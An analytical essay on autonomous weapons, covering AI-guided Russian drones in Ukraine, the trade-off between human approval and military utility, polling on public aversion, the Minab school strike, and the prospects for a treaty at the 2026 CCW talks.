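Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found no equipment that would let an operator control them, but found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones flew through jamming, chose targets independently and used painted markings to follow one another in groups.

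A cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes the evidence that nobody was steering it:

- It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals.
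- Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- Each contained an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- Ukrainian experts said the computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

An operator had sent the drone towards the petrol station, where it was supposed to pick its final target, reportedly a propane tank. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the station (The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026)).

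This is good evidence that no person approved the final target, but weak evidence of a new military advantage, because petrol stations do not move and cruise missiles have long been able to reach a fixed point without a radio link. Autonomous targeting would add a much larger advantage if a drone could find vehicles whose position was unknown at launch. The V2U may be able to do that, but there are no published hit rates for it.

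Accounts of the scale of use also conflict. In July the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia was using large numbers of autonomous Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia, and that drone detectors did not work against them (24 Kanal). In August Meduza still called the system experimental, and wrote that armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. According to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets.

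### Speed, numbers and losses

Autonomy is most clearly indispensable in missile defence. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire at it by itself. The gun has a range of about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. If a sailor had to approve each burst, the gun would often fire too late.

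Attack drones are much slower. CSIS reports that software can now recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 33 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a person with a working video link has time to approve the target or call off the attack. The software still helps that person; a Ukrainian quoted by Radio Svoboda said that the AI marks targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not see.

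Using a few people to control many drones is further from being achieved. Azhnyuk thinks full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". But in early 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, in which drones communicate and adapt to one another. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that a swarm depends on AI to recognise targets, avoid collisions, divide up tasks and coordinate its members. A group of six Molniyas flying the same way falls well short of being a swarm.

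Software can also save much of the labour without choosing the target. If a flight lasts 15 minutes and checking a target takes ten seconds, one person could approve the attacks of 90 drones, provided that software does the flying and the checks never coincide. In practice many checks would coincide, and ten seconds is little time for a careful decision, but flying takes far more of a pilot's time than approving attacks. Guidance software has already made the job easier to learn, and training takes between 30 minutes and a day.

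Reducing losses matters greatly to Ukraine because Russia has many more soldiers. CSIS calls replacing people in direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's forces, and Fedorov has since launched an "Army of Robots" to take over the deadliest roles (Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*). But remote control provides most of this benefit. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and drones and no infantry. Some Ukrainian units operate machine-gun robots from a dugout hundreds of metres away. Full autonomy would mainly help the operators, who have to stay within radio range and are targets too.

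### Mistakes, countermeasures and loss of control

CSIS found that bad weather disrupted the drones' sensors and that fast or camouflaged targets were hard to track. It also says that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people. Both can be true because the software needs constant retraining as the enemy invents new tricks. In Ukraine, recognising a tank is also not enough to tell which side it belongs to, because both armies drive Soviet-designed ones.

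Older systems have made deadly mistakes with easier targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers classified the planes as missiles. Losing a cheap drone to a decoy matters little by comparison, so mistakes reduce the military utility of autonomous drones mainly when they operate near an army's own troops.

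A drone without a radio link is immune to jamming, but the enemy can still shoot it down. Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed Russian AI-equipped Molniya drones for the first time in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Decoys may also work against such drones. Either side can copy a system built from cheap civilian parts, so an early lead may not last.

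Commanders also have reason to be cautious because they cannot call back a drone they cannot contact. The attack goes ahead even if their own soldiers move into the area or the enemy surrenders. Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. The Ukrainian news agency УНН wrote in September 2026, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

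Kokhanovskyy's account fits this reluctance, because Ukraine apparently had a lethal autonomous mode in 2024 but did not adopt it. The tests in Crimea suggest the reluctance depends on circumstances. Few Ukrainian soldiers are there, so a drone is less likely to attack them by mistake.

### How much advantage approval would cost

Ukraine could keep nearly all the gains it has measured even if a rule required a person to approve each attack. The higher hit rates, the saving in drones and the shorter training all come from systems in which a pilot picks the target.

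The military utility lost to the rule depends on how often the link fails before the pilot can choose a target. The table compares drones that attack only with approval with drones that ask for approval while the link works and choose for themselves once it fails. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a drone hits 80 percent of the targets it locks onto and always attacks something when left to choose. The other percentages are illustrative and have no source.

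| Conditions | Link lasts until approval | Drone alone picks a valid target | Valid hits per 100 drones, approval required | Valid hits per 100 drones, autonomy as a fallback | Wrong targets hit with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light jamming | 90% | 60% | 72 | 77 | 3 |
| Heavy jamming | 30% | 60% | 24 | 58 | 22 |
| Heavy jamming, poor recognition | 30% | 20% | 24 | 35 | 45 |

Requiring human approval prevents almost no valid hits under light jamming, but it prevents more than half of them under heavy jamming if the drone recognises targets reasonably well. An army that cares little about hitting the wrong targets always gains from letting the drone attack without approval when jamming blocks the link, which makes this option tempting.

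LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has already used one such drone, the Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to the report, it can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The army could therefore stop requiring approval without buying anything new.

Militaries can avoid jamming while keeping a person in charge. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag. An operator can also approve a fixed target, such as a fuel depot or a bridge, before launch. These methods cannot easily replace a drone that finds and attacks moving vehicles far behind the front, where no link or cable reaches. A rule requiring human approval would reduce military utility most for these drones and for missile defence.

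### What has changed since 2016

A decade ago the main difficulty was that nobody knew what autonomous weapons could do. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six traits to them and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. He concluded that the signs of resistance outweighed the signs of tolerance, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness". He thought neither a pre-emptive ban nor a specific regulation was likely to win meaningful support from states in the immediate future. Lamberth and Scharre make the more general point that states unsure of a new technology's value may prefer to keep the option of using it.

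As Watts forecast, states had not agreed on any binding rule for autonomous weapons by December 2026. There is little doubt that AI guidance is useful when a person has chosen the target, so his reason now applies mainly to weapons that choose their own targets. The public record on these weapons consists of wreckage, observations from the front, one manufacturer's account of a test, and a case in which a drone hit the wrong place.

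Less uncertainty about how useful autonomous weapons are has not made a ban easier. Two decades of research on blinding lasers showed that armies could do without them, but the war in Ukraine has given armies reasons to expect more from autonomy. Watts also found that states give up weapons more readily before they field them. Russia has probably fielded autonomous weapons already, and Ukraine is close to doing so.

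### A weapon like the submarine of 1914

Military AI as a whole is at least as useful as the aeroplane was in 1914, and no army is likely to give it up. Letting weapons choose their own targets is less useful. Its military utility is moderate in most attacks today, because a person can usually approve the target with little loss of effectiveness. It is high against fast missiles, and could become high against moving targets under heavy jamming. Autonomous weapons are therefore much more useful than blinding lasers and expanding bullets, but far less useful than nuclear weapons, which have no substitute as a deterrent.

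The anti-personnel mine has similar utility to autonomous weapons and also attacks without anyone's approval, but the submarine at the start of the First World War is a closer match. Navies had few submarines and disagreed about their value. Obeying the rules on merchant ships meant surfacing, which left submarines vulnerable. Requiring approval for each attack would similarly make drones vulnerable, because they would depend on the radio link that the enemy is trying to cut. Germany followed the rules for only about six months, then alternated between attack and restraint until 1917, when it abandoned the rules entirely in the hope of breaking the deadlock.

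The comparison may exaggerate the pressure to abandon approval. Submarines had no good way to obey the rule and stay safe, while drone pilots can control drones through optical fibres and approve fixed targets in advance. Autonomous weapons have also not yet matched what submarines did in their first months of war, when one German boat sank three British cruisers in a morning. But armies are improving them quickly, and each advance in jamming makes a drone that works without a link to its pilot more valuable.

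## How abhorrent autonomous weapons are thought to be

No injury is unique to autonomous weapons, whereas gas chokes its victims, napalm burns them, and surgeons could show what a mine does to a leg. The Russian drone that exploded near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, would have done the same damage if a person had piloted it.

Douglas (2023) points out in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Killer Robots* that autonomous systems are not strictly weapons, because they control the weapon. If an army automates a soldier with a rifle, it replaces the soldier but keeps the same rifle. People who find autonomous weapons abhorrent are therefore objecting mainly to how the weapon selects its victims, which a photograph cannot show.

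### Dignity, mistakes, accountability and swarms

The experimental study *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, separates objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could resolve from those it could not.

The objection from human dignity belongs to the second group. It holds that software can treat a person only as data, and that a machine that cannot understand the value of a life should not decide to end one. But an artillery shell has no such understanding either, and the gunner who fires it may never see the people it kills. Supporters of the objection can answer that the gunner has at least decided to attack that place at that moment. Someone who launches an autonomous drone has also made a decision, though, and the important difference is how much each person knows about who will die. The objection is therefore strongest against drones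 that hunt people over a wide area for hours, and has almost no force against guns that shoot down missiles.

The claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate depends much more on the state of technology. Current software cannot distinguish fighters from civilians as well as a person can, especially where fighters dress like civilians, and it may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Defenders of the weapons reply that the technology could eventually spare civilians. A machine that is unsure of a target does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It can also combine information from several sensors quickly, and it does not get frightened or angry. These are good reasons to think the technology might become more discriminating than soldiers, but nobody has yet shown that it has done so in combat.

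Critics also warn of a responsibility gap. If a drone kills civilians in a way its commander could not have foreseen, punishing the commander seems unfair, and punishing the drone is meaningless. Some lawyers reply that commanders and programmers would still be liable if they had disregarded the law when they launched or designed the weapon. Marcus Schulzke adds that armies already divide responsibility in this way, since officers answer for soldiers whose choices they do not control. Nobody would be responsible for accidents that could not have been prevented, but those also happen with ordinary weapons.

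The fear of mass killing is more about scale than about whether a human or a machine decides to kill. A massacre normally needs many willing participants, whereas a few people with autonomous drones might be able to attack everyone who fits a description. The film *Slaughterbots*, made with advice from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, dramatised this with tiny drones that recognise and kill their victims. This objection, more than any other, makes autonomous weapons seem like weapons of mass destruction, but it also has the least evidence so far, because armies are still experimenting with small swarms. A treaty between governments would do little to stop a terrorist group from building such drones out of civilian parts.

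### What people say in polls

Campaigners cite public opposition partly for legal reasons. The Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read it as forbidding weapons that most people find abhorrent, although others read it more narrowly.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) found that about 55 percent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops. Objections to the weapons are therefore not limited to civilians unfamiliar with war. The finding does not show why the troops objected, and they may have been worried about their own safety or their jobs.

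Opposition is also widespread outside the United States. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries, and 61 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported it (Human Rights Watch 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, paid for the poll. Most opponents in such polls have said that letting machines kill people would cross a moral line. In a later Ipsos survey, about 53 percent of opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable.

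These polls asked about the weapons without describing a situation or an alternative, so some of the people who opposed the weapons may dislike weapons or war in general. The polls also don't measure how much people care. The best-known appeals against autonomous weapons have been open letters from AI researchers and technology companies, and no public outcry like those over submarines and napalm has followed.

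### Whether the aversion survives a gain in utility

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a version of Carpenter's question but added scenarios in which the weapons had some advantage or other countries were developing them. Opposition fell substantially when autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives, and it also fell when rivals had them. According to the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told an audience that people's moral qualms suddenly go away once they learn that adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

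Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that this was the wrong way to measure public conscience. Horowitz (2016) replied that her survey had been persuasive and was the starting point for his. The two sets of results are compatible, because Carpenter's shows what most Americans thought before anyone offered them a reason to accept the weapons, and Horowitz's shows how they responded to one. Horowitz's is more useful for predicting whether a ban would hold in a war, because governments at war constantly offer such reasons.

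His finding about rivals is easy to misread, however, because someone who wants autonomous weapons because an enemy has them may still prefer that neither side had them. That attitude is consistent with reciprocity, which has sustained other bans. It threatens a ban only if the enemy does not join or cheats.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one for a commander to use in a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the scenario, which differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in whether the military leadership accepted responsibility for civilian deaths.

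Respondents initially had a substantial aversion to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly and significantly towards it when the scenario gave it even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Saying that officers would be responsible made no detectable difference. A follow-up survey provided only limited evidence that people who worried about violations of human dignity were more opposed.

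The experiment shows that much of the aversion to autonomous weapons comes from a belief that machines make more mistakes. If these weapons became more accurate than human operators, or governments persuaded people that they had, much of the opposition would probably disappear. The result does not quite show people trading horror for military advantage, though. A drone that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to an army, but it also kills fewer civilians, so the change in the story both raised utility and reduced one of the main sources of horror.

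A larger experiment suggests that this isn't limited to Americans. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of mistakes affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counts against the suspicion that earlier experiments found support only because their targets were terrorists. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

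Some evidence suggests a deeper aversion. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found that people disliked letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind, a reason that better accuracy would not remove. But the studies covered moral decisions in general, and the military experiments are a better guide to how people choose between two weapons when lives are at stake.

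People also seem less averse to autonomous weapons than to nuclear ones. Most of the Americans whom Allison and colleagues surveyed avoided a nuclear strike even when the alternative was much more likely to fail. That experiment varied different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, the perceived horror of autonomous weapons seems moderate. More people object to them than objected to anti-personnel mines before the 1990s, but they do not inspire the dread that gas did in 1925, and many objectors change their minds when given a reason.

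### Did campaigners copy the wrong model?

Elvira Rosert and the political scientist Frank Sauer think campaigners have made autonomous weapons harder to stigmatise by treating them like landmines. They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. They found that it used the landmine campaign's central argument, that the weapon is indiscriminate, and sought the same kind of treaty.

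In the earlier cases, campaigners could say in a few words that mines maim civilians or that blinding is cruel. "Killer robots" is just as short, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets governments say that a treaty is premature. The mine campaign could also point to a recognisable object and to thousands of amputees. Armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon and switch it on or off, so there is no clear line between good and bad weapons on which to base a stigma.

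Rosert and Sauer mainly object that the argument about indiscriminate attacks may stop being valid. If software becomes able to tell soldiers from civilians, a campaign built on its inability to do so will have helped to justify the weapons. They therefore recommend stressing human dignity, which they expect to provoke a more visceral rejection. They would also replace the call for a ban with a call for a duty to keep weapons under human control.

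The experiments confirm that opposition based on mistakes is fragile, as Rosert and Sauer feared. But they give little reason to expect that appeals to dignity would persuade the public more, since worries about dignity were only weakly linked to opposition, while the risk of mistakes had a large effect. Opponents in the Ipsos polls did say their main concern was that the weapons cross a moral line. People may sincerely give that reason in a poll and still care more about the number of civilians killed when they have to choose between two drones.

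Another reason for campaigners to keep talking about mistakes is that autonomous weapons currently make them. This argument can help win a treaty soon even if it may weaken within a decade. But a treaty won this way could lose support as the technology improves, much as the mine ban lost members when the military situation changed. A duty of human control would be less vulnerable to this because campaigners could defend it on several grounds. By 2020 the campaign had begun to move toward calling for such a duty.

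### The school in Minab

Douglas argues that weapons are easier to regulate after a well-publicised use gives the public a striking image. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American air strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Many critics immediately blamed AI.

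The Pentagon had been using AI to plan the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents. It is unclear whether any of this led to the attack on the school.

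Early reporting on the Iran school strike pointed to human error. The New York Times (2026) found that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building a military target. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI might have prevented it by comparing satellite images or finding the school on the internet.

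Later reports describe a larger role for software. Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). In October Bloomberg reported that Maven had taken the outdated label from military records and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Its sources said that some officers trusted such recommendations too much and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

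These accounts can be reconciled. People left the error in the records, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven quickly passed it on to officers who did not check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create. AI's exact role remains uncertain because the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

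No report suggests that the missile chose its own target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike. The strike is evidence about AI-enabled weapons and human approval. It also complicates critics' argument that nobody will answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, because people planned and approved this strike, and eight months later the public did not know who was responsible.

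### What another shock might do

The rush to blame AI for Minab suggests that many people are ready to be horrified by its use in war. Psychologists have found that people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, where a single accident led Uber to close its programme. He expects people to judge deaths from automation more harshly even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall. But states have a stronger reason to keep autonomous weapons than Uber had to keep self-driving cars, because giving them up could mean losing a war.

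The American military and its critics drew opposite lessons from the strike. By September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The strike did not produce an agreement on autonomous weapons either, and Russia and the United States were still resisting binding rules in November.

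An atrocity clearly committed by an autonomous weapon might have more effect, especially if it killed hundreds of people at once. But investigators would first have to show that no person had chosen the victims, and the government responsible could say that an operator had approved the attack. If the weapon had misidentified its targets, manufacturers would promise better software, and the experiments suggest that many people would accept that. Using a swarm to massacre people deliberately would be harder to excuse, because the software would have worked as intended.

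Past shocks have done more to start negotiations than to change how countries fight. The outcry over the *Lusitania* interrupted Germany's attacks on merchant ships but did not end them, and the countries that most wanted cluster munitions did not join the treaty that followed the war in Lebanon.

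## Which AI weapons could be banned

A ban on all military AI has almost no chance of success. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, because armies use AI for tasks ranging from maintenance to image analysis and AI has no agreed definition. But governments of that period did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Governments today could similarly restrict particular uses of AI, some of which matter far less to armies than others.

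The table scores five uses. The scores are judgments, and the least certain are those for drone swarms, which armies have hardly used.

| Use of AI | What a ban would cost armies | Revulsion | Closest historical case | Prospects of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to launch nuclear weapons | Little | High | Biological weapons, 1972 | Good, but nobody could check compliance |
| Small anti-personnel drone swarms | Little now, perhaps a lot later | High | Gas shells, 1899 | Possible but fragile |
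| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | A moderate and growing amount | Moderate | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Good among states that feel safe, poor among others |
| Recommending targets to commanders | A lot | Moderate | Bombing of cities, 1907–39 | Poor, though states might accept restrictions |
| Autonomous defence against missiles | A great deal | Low | Explosive rounds against aircraft | Almost none |

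### Authority to launch nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia was not part of either statement.

The one plausible military use of automatic launch is to guarantee retaliation if a first strike kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, though by most accounts it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Countries with missile submarines can already retaliate after a first strike, so they would gain little by automating the decision.

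The danger of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is easy to understand. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine with the authority to launch might have acted on the report.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe whether a country was obeying limits on AI in nuclear command. The ban on biological weapons had the same weakness, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. But countries have less reason to cheat on limits on AI in nuclear command. A secret automatic launch system deters nobody, because the enemy doesn't know about it, and it increases its owner's risk of an accidental nuclear war. In the repeated game described earlier, the payoff from breaking the rule alone (T) would then be no higher than the payoff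 from mutual restraint (R). The threshold (T−R)/(T−P) falls to zero or below, so even a government that cares nothing about the future has no reason to break the rule.

The statement by Biden and Xi is not binding, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond might simply accept the AI's output.

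### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Since May 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Frank Sauer told Defense One (2021) that the recommendation was "potentially game-changing", because the ICRC's positions had greatly influenced the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

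Armies would lose little from a ban on unpredictable weapons, since commanders have few uses for a weapon that might attack their own troops. Agreeing on a definition would be harder, because image-recognition software always makes some mistakes that nobody can foresee. States would have to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would sacrifice much more military utility, because an army short of soldiers would like drones to find enemy infantry. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives several reasons for the ban: autonomous weapons might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, police forces might adopt the weapons, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

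The paper's draft rule covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of a mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. Autonomous weapons aimed at people also have a similar military utility to mines, and a ban on them would probably divide states in the same way, by whether they fear an invasion.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. This limit would keep missile defence lawful, which any treaty must do to attract countries with modern navies. States disregarded the 1868 ban on small explosive projectiles once they needed them against aircraft, and they would be even less willing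 to give up defending their ships against missiles.

In battle, it could be hard to distinguish weapons that target people from weapons that target objects. A drone that hunts tanks also kills their crews, which the proposal accepts. But Russian soldiers also attack on motorcycles, and a drone that hunts motorcycles is in effect hunting their riders. A drone unit would gain more by breaking a ban on targeting people than a rifleman gains by breaking the ban on exploding bullets.

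### Banning hardware that everyone can see

A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could change it as soon as they left. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, including remotely controlled ones.

Cold War treaties used the same method. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried. A ban on only the nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

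A ban on small armed drones would be much clearer than a ban on drones that choose their own targets, and wreckage would often be enough to prove a violation. It would also address harm that a ban on autonomy would miss. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in Ukraine in 2025, a 120 percent increase in total casualties from the year before. Russian operators have deliberately attacked civilians while watching them on live video, so requiring human control would not have protected those victims.

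A hardware ban would sacrifice far more military utility now than when Scharre and Lamberth published the idea in October 2022. In 2024 only about one in 200 Ukrainian drones had AI guidance. Some of the others were large or unarmed, but a ban would still have deprived Ukraine of a vast number of ordinary weapons for each AI-guided one. Neither Russia nor Ukraine could accept such a ban during the war, and other armies watching them are unlikely to want one. A ban on possession would also be hard to enforce, because soldiers can turn a civilian quadcopter into a weapon by attaching a grenade.

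A narrower rule might be more realistic. States could ban only armed drones too small to damage anything but a person, much as the delegates at St Petersburg banned only exploding projectiles below a set weight. Armies rarely use such tiny drones as weapons, so they would give up little. The rule would cover the swarms in *Slaughterbots*, but an army could build a swarm from slightly larger drones, which are already common in Ukraine. The ban might also collapse, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did, if tiny drones proved very useful in a war.

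Scharre and Lamberth also consider restricting specialised AI chips if a few suppliers control them and the weapon cannot work without them. Cheap drones don't meet those conditions, because inexpensive civilian computers can guide them. Rules about visible behaviour look more practical in some settings. For example, navies could agree on how unmanned ships should act near other vessels, then watch whether rivals complied. Such rules could prevent accidental clashes in peacetime but wouldn't ban a weapon.

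### AI that recommends targets

Commanders would select targets much more slowly if they gave up AI that recommends them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) illustrates the risks with Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza from 2023. Lavender reportedly generated tens of thousands of potential human targets with an error rate of 10 percent, and officers often spent only 20 seconds on each. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly identified. Israel has said that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently.

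States could agree to restrict these systems without banning them, for example by requiring recent images of each target or a second source of intelligence. But the enemy can see only what an attack hit, not how carefully an officer checked the target. The rules on bombing cities had the same problem. An army might still adopt such checks on its own, because hitting the wrong building wastes a missile and can cause a scandal.

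A treaty on autonomous weapons would be weak if it required only that a person approve each attack, because an army could comply by having someone press a button every few seconds.

### The Geneva talks

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft had already lost some of the provisions that would have restricted armies most. In August the ICRC complained that it contained no ban on targeting people and no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature.

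In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to complete a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal during the week, but the text became weaker throughout the final night, according to Løvold:

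- On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that meant.
- Later drafts promised only an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

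States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 but have not decided its legal force. Jurist reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward".

The 2 a.m. draft no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected, so it seems to have opposed more than a binding treaty. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. The objection may therefore be weak evidence of which limits Russia feared.

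### Four positions on a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgment and that commanders remain accountable for what their weapons do. It also says that fixed standards of human control would make its forces less effective against enemies who ignore those standards. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the mission. For example, an automatic defence against drones may need less human input than an attack drone in a city.

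Russia also considers existing law sufficient and holds that each country should decide how to maintain human control. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm because they are precise and do not get tired. Its forces' attacks on civilians in Ukraine make it hard to believe that this is the main reason for its position. In a 2024 submission, Russia also defended the "legitimate defense interests" of states.

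China says it would support a treaty "when conditions are ripe". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), it would ban only weapons that meet five conditions at once:

1. they are lethal;
2. no human can intervene while they operate;
3. nobody can stop them once they have started;
4. their effects are indiscriminate;
5. they evolve in ways their users do not control.

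Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on these terms would probably hold, for the same reason the ban on undetectable fragments has. But it would leave nearly every useful autonomous weapon lawful.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. They argued that governments had not designed the existing laws of war for machines that decide whom to attack. Before the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate. By the middle of the conference, the group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

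### Does utility explain who resisted?

Military utility explains much of the resistance to a treaty. The American argument about effectiveness is openly about utility, and Russia has probably already used autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The United States also wants to keep the option of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on them in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. RSIS notes that in February 2026 the Pentagon used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that navigates to its target on its own, against Iran. If an operator chose the target beforehand, LUCAS was not acting as an autonomous weapon, but a treaty might limit how the United States develops it. Most of the countries that want a treaty would give up less under one.

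China fits the pattern less well. It is developing many autonomous systems, but in November 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution that the United States and Russia opposed. China risks little by supporting a treaty, though, as long as its conditions remain unmet and Russia is willing to block negotiations. Under a consensus rule, other governments with doubts can stay quiet too, so their public positions may not show how much they value the weapons.

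General hostility to arms treaties could also explain the American and Russian positions. A month after that vote, the United States and Russia cast the only votes against the annual resolution on cluster munitions.

In the Lima statement, the United States and China readily endorsed human control in an area where automation offers them little. This supports the explanation based on military utility, but it is not a clean test, because a joint statement is much easier to accept than a treaty and the American government changed two months later.

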